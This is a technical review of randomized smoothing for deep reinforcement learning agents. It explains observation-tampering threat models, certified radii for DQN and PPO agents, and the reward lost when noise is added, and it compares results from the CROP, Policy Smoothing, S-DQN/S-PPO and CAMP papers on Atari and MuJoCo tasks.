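# Randomized smoothing for deep reinforcement learning: clean reward, certified robustness and the gap between them

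## What a smoothed agent is and what it is protected against

Randomized smoothing makes a neural network's output provably stable. It adds random noise to the input, often many times, and bases the final output on how the network responds to the noisy copies. Researchers developed it for image classifiers, and since 2021 several groups have applied it to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses one action after another, for instance in a video game or at the joints of a simulated robot. The trained network is the base agent, and the same network acting on noisy copies of its observations is a smoothed agent. Smoothing provides a mathematical guarantee against someone who tampers slightly with the observations. It has usually lowered the clean reward, the score that the agent collects when nobody tampers, and much of the later work tries to recover the lost reward.

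### Agents, rewards, DQN and PPO

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action, and the agent receives a numerical reward. An episode is one complete run of the task, such as a game of Pong, and the episode reward is the sum of the rewards in that run. Training algorithms usually discount future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1, but result tables mostly give the undiscounted sum. The agent sees only an observation of the state, such as the pixels on a screen or a list of joint angles and speeds, and its policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action. The attacks in this field change the observation while leaving the state itself unchanged.

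A deep Q-network, or DQN, suits tasks with a small number of actions. The network takes the observation and returns a Q-value for each action, which estimates the discounted reward still to come if the agent takes that action now and acts as well as it can afterwards. Correct Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, under which Q(s, a) equals the immediate reward plus the discount factor γ times the expected value of max Q(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions available there. Training minimises the squared difference between the two sides over stored experience. The agent then takes the action with the highest Q-value, so a small change in the input has no effect on its choice until another action's Q-value becomes the highest, at which point the agent switches entirely to that action.

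For continuous actions, such as the torque at a robot's knee, the usual choice is proximal policy optimization (PPO), whose network outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution for each component of the action. During training, the agent samples from that distribution. The algorithm makes actions that did better than expected more likely, and it clips the objective so that moving the policy far in a single update brings no further gain. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) keeps the spread the same in every state, so a change in the observation changes only the mean. *Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) drops the spread at test time and uses the mean as the action.

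### An attacker who changes the observation and leaves the world alone

The standard threat model comes from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020). When the environment is in state s, an adversary replaces the agent's observation of s with another from a set of permitted neighbours. The agent chooses its action from this false observation, but the environment's next state depends on the true s and that action. The paper gives the example of a car that plans its route by GPS. An error in the coordinates does not change the car's position, but it can cause the car to hit a wall. Similarly, altering the pixels an agent sees in Pong does not move the ball.

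All of this happens at test time, when the network's weights no longer change. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) assumes the worst case, in which an adversary may perturb every observation, and follows Kerckhoffs's principle that a defence should not depend on secrecy. Because an attacker can watch an episode unfold, *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) allows each perturbation to depend on the states, actions and noise of earlier steps, which makes the attacker an adaptive adversary. A guarantee about observations does not cover the threats studied in other research on "robust" reinforcement learning, such as changed friction or mass, a rival player who acts in the world, or corrupted rewards during training.

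An attack can reduce an agent's score to the lowest possible. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues in 2020, an ordinary DQN won Pong 21 to 0, but lost every point when the attacker could alter each pixel by a single grey level, 1/255 of its range. In Freeway, the score fell from 34 to 0.

The neural network is probably the main source of this vulnerability in Atari games, but an agent without one can also be vulnerable. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent on a small grid follows an exactly optimal policy, stored as a table, to a target worth +1, past traps worth −1. If the adversary may misreport the agent's position by one cell, it can repeatedly drive the agent into a trap. The 2020 paper has a smaller example with three states, in which the optimal policy earns nothing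 under attack, while a policy that acts at random still earns something because false observations don't affect its actions. Some tension between clean reward and robustness therefore comes from the task itself, and a smoother network would not remove it.

The 2021 paper also shows how to search for the worst attack. Once the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process in which the agent's loss is the adversary's reward, so any standard algorithm can train the adversary. The learned adversary needed no access to the agent's gradients. In tests on two simulated walking robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, it made them run the wrong way and collect large negative rewards, whereas earlier attacks had made them stop.

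### Measuring the attack

An attack budget limits the size of the perturbation, which is a list of changes, one for each pixel or sensor reading. Its ℓ∞ size is the largest single change. Its ℓ2 size is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ∞ budget allows the attacker to change every pixel slightly, whereas an ℓ2 budget also allows large changes to a few pixels. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 allows the attacker to change one pixel across its whole range, or 100 pixels by about 25 levels each on the 0–255 scale.

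A small ℓ∞ budget can allow a large ℓ2 change, because changing each of N pixels by ε gives a change of ℓ2 size ε√N. For a grey frame of 84 by 84 pixels, a common input for Atari agents, √N is 84, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 allows an ℓ2 size of 4.2.

Budgets also differ in whether they cover a single step or a whole episode. A per-step budget ε caps each perturbation separately. An episode budget B caps the ℓ2 norm of all the perturbations concatenated, so the attacker can distribute them unevenly across steps. Kumar and colleagues prefer the episode budget because it allows this. In Pong, for example, an attacker does best to concentrate its perturbations on the moments when the ball nears the paddle. A perturbation of ℓ2 norm ε at each of H steps uses up an episode budget of B = ε√H. Sun and colleagues take H = 2,500 for their Atari games, so a per-step ℓ2 budget of 0.005 corresponds to B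 = 0.25.

This arithmetic matters for reading any result in the field, because Gaussian noise yields guarantees in ℓ2 while most attack experiments use ℓ∞. Sun and colleagues attack their Atari agents at ℓ∞ budgets up to 0.05 and certify episode reward at per-step ℓ2 budgets up to 0.005. On an 84-by-84 frame, the largest of these attacks could have an ℓ2 norm about 800 times the largest certified budget.

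### What smoothing proves for a classifier

The guarantee behind most smoothed agents comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Take any classifier f. The smoothed classifier g returns, for an input x, the class that f returns most often when Gaussian noise lands on every entry of x. The standard deviation σ of that noise is the noise level. Suppose f returns the leading class with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB. Then g returns the same class for every perturbed input whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

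R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here R is the certified radius, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64, enough to cover a change of 163 levels in a single pixel or about 5 levels in each of 1,000 pixels. If pA falls to 0.6 and pB rises to 0.4, R drops to 0.13.

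The argument is simplest with two classes. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. When δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so a class that takes 90% of the old cloud must still take a large share of the new one. The leading class loses the most when f has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its share is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), which in the example falls to one half when ‖δ‖ reaches 0.64. The argument does not depend on how f works internally. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no method can certify a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

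The defender cannot compute pA and pB exactly for a neural network, so it estimates them by running the network on many noisy samples, and the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Increasing σ enlarges the radius but also obscures the image, so smoothed classifiers were already losing clean accuracy before smoothing was applied to agents. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the classifier with σ = 0.25 labelled 67% of unperturbed images correctly, and 49% provably so at radius 0.5. With σ = 1.0, it labelled 44% correctly, and 12% provably so at radius 3.0.

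A DQN looks much like a classifier whose classes are actions, so smoothing can be adapted from classifiers. Wu and colleagues average the Q-values over the noisy copies (mean smoothing). Sun and colleagues count how often each action has the highest Q-value (hard smoothing), and for PPO they take the median action (median smoothing). Kumar and colleagues use a single noisy copy at each step. A continuous action has no label to hold fixed, so the corresponding guarantee is an action bound, an interval that the action provably cannot leave. Certifying the score requires a further guarantee, a reward lower bound that holds for any attack within the budget.

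### Robust agents without smoothing

Smoothing is an alternative to methods that make an agent robust during training, but it can also be combined with them. Most published comparisons add noise to an agent trained with such a method and mark the result "+RS".

SA-DQN, from the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues, adds a penalty to the DQN loss whenever some permitted perturbation would let another action overtake, or nearly overtake, the best one. SGLD-PPO, from the same paper, penalises the distance that a perturbation can move PPO's mean action. It finds a bad perturbation using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a noisy gradient search. RADIAL, by Oikarinen and colleagues, bounds each network output under any permitted perturbation by passing ranges of values through the network layer by layer. For a DQN, it then penalises overlap between the range of the chosen action and the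 ranges of worse ones. WocaR, as Sun and colleagues describe it, trains the agent to improve its worst-case reward.

ATLA, from the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues, alternates between training the agent and training the adversary, each against the current version of the other. PA-ATLA splits the adversary into a learned part, which selects the direction to push the agent's action, and a fixed gradient step, which computes the perturbation to push it that way.

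These methods mostly deliver empirical robustness, meaning that the agent keeps its reward under the attacks that have been tried. This doesn't imply a guarantee. In the 2020 results, a version of SA-DQN trained against gradient attacks kept its perfect score of 21 in Pong under attack at 1/255, yet the verification method could not certify any of its actions. (Verification can certify actions without smoothing, so certificates are not unique to smoothed agents.) Empirical robustness can also end abruptly. In tests by Sun and colleagues, a RADIAL agent scored 20.0 in Pong at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02 and −20.2 at 0.03.

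Small-norm changes are only one kind of tampering. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) reports that plainly trained agents held up better than SA-DQN and RADIAL agents in tests that varied brightness, contrast, rotation and compression artefacts. Smoothing has the same limitation, since brightening an 84-by-84 frame by a tenth of the pixel range is a change with an ℓ2 size of 8.4, far beyond the radius in the worked example.

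### The test environments

Five environments recur, and three of them are Atari games, which the agent plays from the screen with a handful of discrete actions. The other two are Walker, a two-legged body, and Hopper, a one-legged body, in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Their reward grows as the body moves forward without falling. Sun and colleagues report the scores below for plain DQN and PPO agents with no robust training or smoothing. The attacked scores are the lowest for each agent, at ℓ∞ budgets of 0.01 and above for the games and 0.075 for the two bodies.

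| Environment | Score range | Plain agent, clean | Plain agent, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −21 to 21 | 21.0 | −21.0 |
| Freeway | 0 to about 34 | 34.0 | 0.0 |
| RoadRunner | from 0; good agents reach 40,000 to 50,000 | 48,320 | 0 |
| Walker | good agents reach 4,000 to 5,000 | 4,301 | 275 |
| Hopper | good agents reach 3,000 to 3,800 | 3,321 | 695 |

A Pong score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, so 0 means an even game and −21 means the agent lost every point. The early smoothing papers also use simpler control tasks such as CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart.

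### From CROP to CAMP

Two papers brought Gaussian smoothing to deep reinforcement learning, both circulated in 2021 and presented at ICLR 2022. In CROP, Wu and colleagues certified single actions and episode reward for DQN agents, and used the method to compare nine existing training algorithms. In Policy Smoothing, Kumar and colleagues certified the episode reward directly and proved their bound against an adaptive adversary.

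Sun and colleagues (ICML 2024) reported that such agents had low clean reward and were barely harder to attack than their base agents. They attributed this to smoothing the agents only at test time, after training them without the noise, and proposed two agents that train with it. S-DQN places a denoiser, a network that tries to remove the noise, in front of a trained DQN. S-PPO applies median smoothing throughout PPO training.

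*CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) introduced Certified-rAdius-Maximizing Policy (CAMP), which trains a DQN on a quantity derived from the certificate itself. Its account of earlier work does not match the one from 2024. Wang and colleagues say that existing provable defences, including Policy Smoothing, already trained on noisy observations, but that the field lacked a training method designed for provable robustness under smoothing. Sun and colleagues had by then published two methods that they claimed were designed for this purpose.

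## Why adding noise to a trained agent costs reward

A smoothed agent has to play with added noise even when there is no attacker. Sun and colleagues measured how much reward agents trained without noise lose when it is added. In Pong, the plain DQN's mean score fell from 21.0 to −20.8. The spread was 0.4, which fits an agent that won only one point across five games.

### How much reward the noise costs

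Robustly trained DQNs did no better. Each cell below shows the clean reward without smoothing, then with it. The smoothing noise level is 0.1 in Pong and Freeway and 0.05 in RoadRunner.

| Base agent | Pong | Freeway | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 21.0 → −20.8 | 34.0 → 22.2 | 48,320 → 29,640 |
| SA-DQN | 21.0 → −21.0 | 30.0 → 22.2 | 46,680 → 18,520 |
| RADIAL | 21.0 → −21.0 | 32.6 → 22.2 | 39,620 → 13,420 |
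| WocaR | 20.0 → −21.0 | 32.2 → 22.2 | 32,480 → 5,120 |

The smoothed agents differ much from one another only in RoadRunner, where the robustly trained ones lost the most. The plain DQN lost 39% of its score, SA-DQN 60%, RADIAL 66% and WocaR 84%. Sun and colleagues don't explain this order. It complicates the choice of a base agent, because Wu and colleagues had found that robustly trained agents generally have larger certified radii after smoothing than plain ones, so the agents with better guarantees can be the ones that play worst.

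PPO agents lost far less, at a noise level of 0.2. (That number is not comparable with the Atari levels, since joint angles and speeds have a different scale from pixels.)

| Base agent | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 4,301 → 3,582 | 3,321 → 3,211 |
| SGLD-PPO | 4,329 → 4,290 | 2,772 → 2,354 |
| RADIAL | 2,221 → 1,804 | 3,291 → 3,298 |
| WocaR | 4,110 → 4,013 | 3,652 → 3,535 |
| ATLA | 3,564 → 4,129 | 3,577 → 3,278 |
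| PA-ATLA | 2,548 → 1,325 | 3,508 → 3,537 |

Plain PPO lost 17% of its reward in Walker and 3% in Hopper. It lost under 2% on three other simulated bodies, falling from 6,141 to 6,106 on Ant, from 5,371 to 5,272 on HalfCheetah and from 4,913 to 4,875 on Humanoid. In Walker, PA-ATLA lost almost half its reward, while ATLA gained 565 points. Both had trained against an adversary that altered their observations, so that kind of training can't by itself explain either result.

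### The same score four times in Freeway

In the Freeway column, four networks trained in four different ways all score 22.2 with a spread of 2.2. Agents that merely played worse would be unlikely to agree so closely. Most likely, all four took the same actions in the same test episodes, and the simplest way to do that is to repeat a single action. In Freeway, the player moves a chicken up across a busy road and scores a point for each crossing, so an agent that always moves up would still score fairly often without reacting to the traffic.

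Sun and colleagues do not comment on the repeated score, so this is an inference, but other numbers in their paper support it. Under gradient-based attack, the smoothed RADIAL and WocaR agents scored exactly 22.2 at every ℓ∞ budget from 0.01 to 0.05, as would an agent whose action does not depend on its observation. The three robustly trained agents also have identical reward lower bounds, computed from 1,000 noisy episodes per agent, of 20 at the four smaller budgets and 19 at the largest.

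The plain DQN fits this pattern less well. Its score dropped to 0 under the weakest attack, so its choice of action still depended on the input, and its lower bounds fall from 13 to 9. Those bounds use one noisy copy of the input per step, and a single copy may sometimes change this network's action even if a combination of several copies rarely does.

If the inference is right, the agents lost all of their skill rather than a third of it, and still scored 22.2 out of 34 because Freeway gives a high reward for moving up. Pong gives no reward for a constant action, which would explain why the same noise level looks so much more destructive there.

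### Inputs unlike anything in training

The best-supported cause of the loss is that noisy frames lie far from the frames the network was trained on. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 shifts a typical pixel by about 25 grey levels. Across all 7,056 pixels of an Atari frame, the noise has an ℓ2 norm of about σ√N = 0.1 × 84 = 8.4. In so many dimensions the norm hardly varies (its standard deviation is about 0.07), so practically every noisy copy is about 8.4 away from the clean frame.

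During training, the loss function constrains a DQN's Q-values only for inputs that resemble its stored experience, so the Q-values can be arbitrary at a distance of 8.4 from a clean frame. Combining the network's outputs over many noisy copies of a frame removes the error that varies from copy to copy, but keeps the error that all the copies share. If the noise pushes the network towards "up" on every copy, the combined output of a thousand copies will also be pushed towards "up".

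An experiment by Sun and colleagues supports this explanation. They placed a denoiser in front of the plain DQN and trained only the denoiser. With the noise still on, scores recovered to 20.4 in Pong, 34.0 in Freeway and 47,480 in RoadRunner. The noisy frames must therefore still contain the information the agent needs, and the trained network can still play when its input resembles the frames it was trained on.

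At higher noise levels, this cause no longer explains all of the lost reward. With σ = 0.15, the RoadRunner agent scored only 16,860 even with a denoiser trained at that level. The noise may hide details that the agent needs, or the denoiser may be too weak, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Small gaps between Q-values

Noise changes a DQN's action only when it gives another action the highest Q-value. In many states the top two Q-values are probably close, because the agent can correct a poor move at the next step. In Pong, for instance, when the ball is on the far side of the screen, moving the paddle now or a moment later makes almost no difference to the outcome. When the top two values are this close, a small change in the network's output is enough to reverse their order.

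Only Wang and colleagues have measured these gaps directly. They let agents play 10,000 episodes of Cartpole, the pole-balancing task, and recorded the smallest gap between the best and second-best Q-value for each agent. For ordinary DQNs it was zero, whether or not the agents had trained on noise. This is weak evidence about the loss of clean reward, because it is the minimum over as many as two million decisions and the typical gap is unknown. Cartpole also has only four sensor readings, while an Atari frame has thousands of pixels. A more direct test would count how often the noise changes the chosen action, which Sun and colleagues do not report.

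Small gaps also have a harmless side. If two actions really are almost equally good, taking the wrong one costs almost nothing. The Bellman equation makes this exact. Let Q(s, a) here be the true value that the network tries to estimate, and V(s) the highest such value in state s. Without discounting, the expected reward at step t is Q(s_t, a_t) minus the expected value of V(s_{t+1}). Adding this up over an episode, most of the V terms cancel, and what remains is

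expected score = V(s₀) − E[ Σ ( V(s_t) − Q(s_t, a_t) ) ].

The term in the inner brackets is what the agent gives up at step t by not taking the best action. It is zero when the noise replaces the best action with an equally good one. The total loss is the sum of these terms over the states the noisy agent visits.

In Pong, a fall in score from 21 to −21 is a loss of 42 points. Over the 2,500 steps that Sun and colleagues assume for an Atari episode, that averages 0.017 points per step. Missing the ball 21 times is also enough to cause it. Errors where the gap is small can therefore ruin an agent only if the noise causes them at nearly every step. If errors are less frequent, the noise must also be reversing choices where the gap is large, which could well happen when a network receives unfamiliar input.

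### Errors that build up over an episode

The formula also shows how one error can lead to others. A wrong action takes the agent to a state it would otherwise have avoided. If it seldom visited such states in training, its Q-values there are less accurate even on clean input, and it is likely to lose more reward at the next step. An image classifier's errors do not compound this way, because misclassifying one image does not change the next.

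Wang and colleagues build their training method on the premise that per-step errors accumulate and reduce a smoothed agent's guaranteed reward. They use this premise as a step in a derivation and do not measure how much of the loss comes from accumulation. Accumulation seems to be limited in Pong. Kumar and colleagues point out that the rounds of a Pong game are only loosely coupled, because the paddle positions and the ball's momentum carry over from one round to the next but the ball's position does not. An early mistake therefore does little damage to later rounds, and an agent that loses almost every round must be making new mistakes in each one. Errors may still build up within a round, as the paddle drifts away from where the ball will arrive.

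### Why PPO loses less

Sun and colleagues observe that PPO agents tolerate Gaussian noise better than DQN agents, so they train PPO without a denoiser, but they don't explain the difference. One plausible reason is that PPO's actions are continuous. A small error in the network's output changes the torque at a joint only slightly, whereas it can make a DQN choose a different action. Noise at successive steps is also independent, so errors in torque partly cancel, and the body's inertia smooths out much of the rest. PPO also samples its actions at random throughout training, so the agent gets practice recovering from slightly wrong movements.

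The size of the observation is a more doubtful explanation. Plain PPO lost less reward in Humanoid, where the observation has several hundred numbers, than in Walker, where it has 17 and the noise has an ℓ2 norm of only about 0.8.

No experiment supports any of these explanations. The DQN and PPO results differ in algorithm, task, observation type and action type at once. Training PPO to play Pong from screen images, and adding noise only at test time, would separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the task.

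### Whether earlier agents trained on noise

All of these losses occurred in agents that had no noise added until test time. Sun and colleagues present this as the field's practice before their work. Their table of methods also lists Policy Smoothing as "PPO only", with no DQN implementation.

The Policy Smoothing paper contradicts both statements. Kumar and colleagues write that they add noise during training as well as at test time. They trained DQNs on Cartpole, Pong and Freeway. They used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm for continuous actions that trains a Q-network and a policy network together, for Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill. They used no PPO agents, so the 2024 account is wrong on this point.

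CROP is harder to classify because Wang and colleagues cite it alongside Policy Smoothing as an example of training on Gaussian noise, while Sun and colleagues describe it as smoothing at test time. In CROP, Wu and colleagues certified agents from nine training algorithms, so neither description necessarily fits all of them.

The error does not invalidate the measurements, but they describe different agents from the ones the label suggests. The agents that Sun and colleagues label "previous smoothed agents" are "+RS" combinations that they assembled themselves. Their scores show what happens when noise is added to a network that was trained without it. We can learn little from them about the agents that Kumar and colleagues trained with noise from the start.

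### Two opposite results for DQNs trained on noise

Experiments disagree on whether a DQN can learn from noisy frames without a denoiser, but two suggest that it can. Kumar and colleagues trained such agents on a version of Pong that ends after one point, with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. Their guaranteed mean reward under any attack within the budget was higher than the reward an undefended agent kept under attack. Agents that could not play would have had no such guarantee. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of DQN as a baseline for one-round Pong and Freeway. They describe CAMP's improvement over it in Atari games as subtle, so the baseline must have been playing reasonably well.

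Sun and colleagues report the reverse. With no attacker present, their agent trained without the denoiser scored −21.0 in Pong, 0.0 in Freeway and 960 in RoadRunner. They conclude that such agents are hard to train without a denoiser. A plain DQN with noise added after training did better in all three games, scoring −20.8, 22.2 and 29,640.

Noise level is an unlikely explanation because the two studies used similar values. Wang and colleagues used σ = 0.05 and 0.1 with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, and Sun and colleagues used σ = 0.1 in Pong and Freeway and 0.05 in RoadRunner.

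Game length varies widely. One-round Pong takes about 100 steps, and Kumar and colleagues stopped Freeway after 250, while Sun and colleagues played full games. A longer game gives the agent more chances to fail, but it shouldn't turn a competent player into one that never scores. For example, an agent that wins 80% of single rounds would concede about five points in a game to 21 and finish near +16. Kumar and colleagues couldn't obtain a useful guarantee for full Pong, but they trace this to the bound, which assumes that any perturbation can affect all later rewards, so the failure isn't evidence that the agent had stopped playing well.

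Training length is the most plausible cause. Kumar and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, trained their Atari agents for 10 million steps. Sun and colleagues trained for 300,000 frames, which was enough to train a denoiser in front of a network that could already play. If the version without a denoiser also got 300,000 frames and started from scratch, it had hardly begun to learn. On the schedule of Kumar and colleagues, learning starts only after 100,000 steps, and at step 300,000 the agent still picks about 70% of its actions at random. Wang and colleagues add that training typically takes longer to converge when the noise is stronger.

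Sun and colleagues do not say whether the network in this ablation started from scratch or from the trained DQN. If it started from the trained DQN, the short training explains less of the result, and the loss function may be part of the cause. Their loss compares a Q-value computed from a noisy frame with a target computed from a clean one. This is safe with a denoiser, because the Q-network itself never changes and its values for clean frames stay correct. Without a denoiser, the Q-network presumably has to change to fit noisy frames, and its targets for clean frames may drift as it does. The loss that Wang and colleagues give for ordinary noise training uses noisy frames on both sides, so the targets are computed from the same kind of frame that the network is trained on.

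Luck and selection may also have contributed. Kumar and colleagues found training on Freeway so unstable that they trained five agents at each noise level and kept the best. In every environment, they saved the model with the highest validation score. They also gave the Atari network the four latest frames, each with its own noise, so it had four noisy views of a slowly changing scene. Repeating the ablation for 10 million steps, with several runs and everything else unchanged, would show how much of the failure comes from the short training.

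## Guaranteeing a single action

Smoothing lowers reward but lets a defender certify each decision, with a radius for a DQN and an action bound for PPO. Neither guarantee covers the total reward, because one changed action can lead the agent into states that nobody has certified.

The size of the guarantee depends on how the agent combines its noisy copies. Mean, hard and median smoothing give different formulas, but their proofs all use the same fact about Gaussian noise.

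### How fast a smoothed function can change

Let h be any function of the observation with values between 0 and 1, and let ĥ(s) be its average when Gaussian noise of level σ is added to s. Then σΦ⁻¹(ĥ(s)) is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most d when the observation moves by a distance d.

To see why, fix the average at ĥ(s) = p and choose a direction u. The slope of ĥ along u is E[h(s + δ)(δ·u)]/σ², where δ is the noise. This is largest when h equals 1 on the copies whose noise points furthest along u and 0 on the rest, so that the boundary between them is flat and perpendicular to u. In that worst case the slope is φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the normal density. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so the product of the two slopes and σ is exactly 1. Cohen and colleagues note that their radius for classifiers follows from this result, which others published after them.

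Suppose every action has a smoothed score between 0 and 1, and the agent takes the highest-scoring action. An attacker who wants to switch the action from a₁ to the runner-up a₂ must close the gap between their transformed scores. A perturbation of size d lowers the higher one by at most d and raises the lower one by at most d, so no perturbation shorter than half the gap can change the action. Half the gap is therefore the radius for the action, which explains the factor σ/2 in its formula.

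### Averaging Q-values

In CROP, Wu and colleagues take the average Q-value of each action over the noisy copies, written Q̃(s, a), and choose the action with the highest average. Q-values don't lie between 0 and 1, so the proof has to rescale them by their lowest and highest possible values, Vmin and Vmax. The certified radius is

r = (σ/2) [ Φ⁻¹((Q̃(s, a₁) − Vmin)/(Vmax − Vmin)) − Φ⁻¹((Q̃(s, a₂) − Vmin)/(Vmax − Vmin)) ].

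An average over m copies is only an estimate of Q̃, so the defender subtracts a margin from the best action's value and adds the same margin to the runner-up's. By Hoeffding's inequality, the margin is (Vmax − Vmin)√(ln(1/α)/(2m)), where α is the accepted chance that each of the two bounds is wrong. With 100 copies and α = 0.05, the margin is 12.2% of the range Vmax − Vmin.

Sun and colleagues use an example to show how much the range matters. In it, the two averages are 3 and −3, and σ is 0.1.

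| | Range [−10, 10] | Range [−3.5, 3.5] |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling margin | 2.45 | 0.86 |
| Best action, corrected and rescaled | 0.528 | 0.806 |
| Runner-up, corrected and rescaled | 0.472 | 0.194 |
| Certified radius | 0.007 | 0.086 |
| Radius with unlimited samples | 0.039 | 0.147 |

For the same two averages, the narrower range gives a radius twelve times larger. Part of the difference comes from sampling error, because the margin allowed for it grows with the range, but the radius would still be almost four times larger with unlimited samples.

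Nobody knows the true range of a deep Q-network. Wu and colleagues estimate it by recording Q-values while the agent plays, which can't cover every possible frame. If the estimate is too narrow, the formula can overstate the radius. For example, an average of 3 on a scale that ends at 3.5 implies that nearly all of the noisy copies have high values, so a small shift of the noise can't lower the average by much. But if the network returns −10 for some nearby frames, a small shift towards those frames can lower the average much faster. The formula would then give a radius of 0.086, when the proof supports only 0.007.

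Sun and colleagues make this criticism of CROP, but the formula they give for CROP omits a step. Wu and colleagues clip every Q-value to the estimated range before averaging. The clipped function can't leave that range, and the agent acts on the clipped averages, so the certificate is valid for any choice of Vmin and Vmax. A poor estimate can still affect which action the agent chooses, because if two actions both have values above Vmax, clipping makes them equal and the agent can't tell which is better. The criticism therefore applies to mean smoothing without clipping, not to CROP as Wu and colleagues describe it.

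A more serious weakness is that the best action needs a large lead. The method can certify it only if its average Q-value exceeds the runner-up's by twice the sampling margin. With 100 copies, the required lead is 24% of the whole range, so few states may qualify, since the top two Q-values are probably close in many states. With the 10,000 copies that Wu and colleagues used, the required lead falls to 2.4%.

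### Counting votes

Hard smoothing does not need the range of the Q-values. Each noisy copy casts one vote for the action with the highest Q-value, and Q̃(s, a) becomes the expected share of votes for action a. Because vote shares already lie between 0 and 1, Sun and colleagues can use the classifier's radius directly, with the vote shares of the top two actions in place of pA and pB.

For m sampled votes, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of Δ = √(ln(1/α)/(2m)). The certified value replaces Q̃(s, a₁) with a₁'s observed share of the votes minus Δ, and Q̃(s, a₂) with a₂'s observed share plus Δ. With 100 votes and two actions, the leading action needs at least 63 votes for the certified radius to be above zero. The proof treats everything between the observation and the vote as one function, so it still holds with a denoiser in front of the Q-network.

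Voting measures how consistently an action ranks first, while averaging measures the size of its lead. Suppose one action has a Q-value of 1.01 on every noisy copy and another has 1.00. The vote is unanimous, so only the number of samples limits the radius. With mean smoothing and a Q-value range of 20, the radius would be below 0.0001 even with unlimited samples. But voting ignores the size of a mistake. An action that is slightly better on 60% of the copies and disastrous on the other 40% wins the vote, while averaging would reject it.

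Both certificates describe an ideal agent that combines infinitely many noisy copies. An actual agent samples a finite number at each step, so it can choose a different action when the perturbation is nearly as large as the radius. For example, with two actions, σ = 0.1 and a true vote share of 90% for the leader, the radius is 0.128. A worst-case perturbation 90% as large reduces the leader's share to 55%, and an agent with 100 votes would then choose the other action about 15% of the time. Cohen and colleagues' classifier can decline to answer when the vote is close, but a game-playing agent has to act, so Wu and colleagues let theirs take the top action whether or not it is certified.

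### The measured radii

Sun and colleagues compared their S-DQN agents, which use votes, with CROP-style agents, which use averages. Every agent used 100 copies per step. The last row, which is not from their paper, gives the largest radius that 100 copies can certify at each game's noise level.

| Agent | Rule | Pong | Freeway | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-DQN on a RADIAL agent | votes | 0.1044 | 0.1134 | 0.0576 |
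| S-DQN trained under attack | votes | 0.0502 | 0.0766 | 0.0520 |
| S-DQN on a plain DQN | votes | 0.0619 | 0.0774 | 0.0502 |
| RADIAL+RS | averages | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| SA-DQN+RS | averages | 0.0615 | 0.0665 | 0.0000 |
| Plain DQN+RS | averages | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Largest possible value | either | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.058 |

The comparison changes both the agent and the smoothing rule, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from better training. In Freeway, for example, the RADIAL+RS agent probably repeats a single action whatever it observes, since its score stays at 22.2. If so, its vote would be unanimous and its radius would be 0.116, larger than any S-DQN's. Under averaging, its radius is zero, presumably because its best Q-value doesn't lead by a quarter of the range. Applying the voting rule to the "+RS" agents would show how much the rule contributes.

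A large radius also doesn't mean the action is good. In Pong, SA-DQN+RS has a radius of 0.0615 and loses every point. The S-DQN built on a plain DQN has almost the same radius, 0.0619, but a clean score of 20.4.

The noise level put the CROP-style agents at a further disadvantage in Pong. Sun and colleagues used a σ of 0.1, although Wu and colleagues had found that values between 0.01 and 0.03 suited almost all the agents they tested on that game.

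Wu and colleagues used 10,000 copies per step and reported far larger radii in Freeway, 1.6 for RADIAL at σ = 1.0 and more than 2.0 for SA-DQN at σ = 4.0. A radius of 1.6 covers a change of nearly five grey levels in every pixel of an 84-by-84 frame. These radii are hard to accept as reported, partly because noise at σ = 4.0 has a standard deviation four times the full range of a pixel. A radius of 1.6 at σ = 1.0 also requires the best action's average to exceed the runner-up's by at least 84% of the whole range, which is implausible for ordinary Q-values.

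Clipping could explain this. If strong noise pushes the raw Q-values far outside the estimated range, the clipped values collect at its two ends, and averaging them is close to taking a vote. The agent may then be choosing "up" on every frame. Wu and colleagues report no fall in clean reward for these agents even at σ = 4.0, in episodes of 500 steps. This conflicts with Sun and colleagues' results for RADIAL, which dropped from 32.6 to 22.2 over full games at σ = 0.1. Part of the loss may not show up in the shorter episodes.

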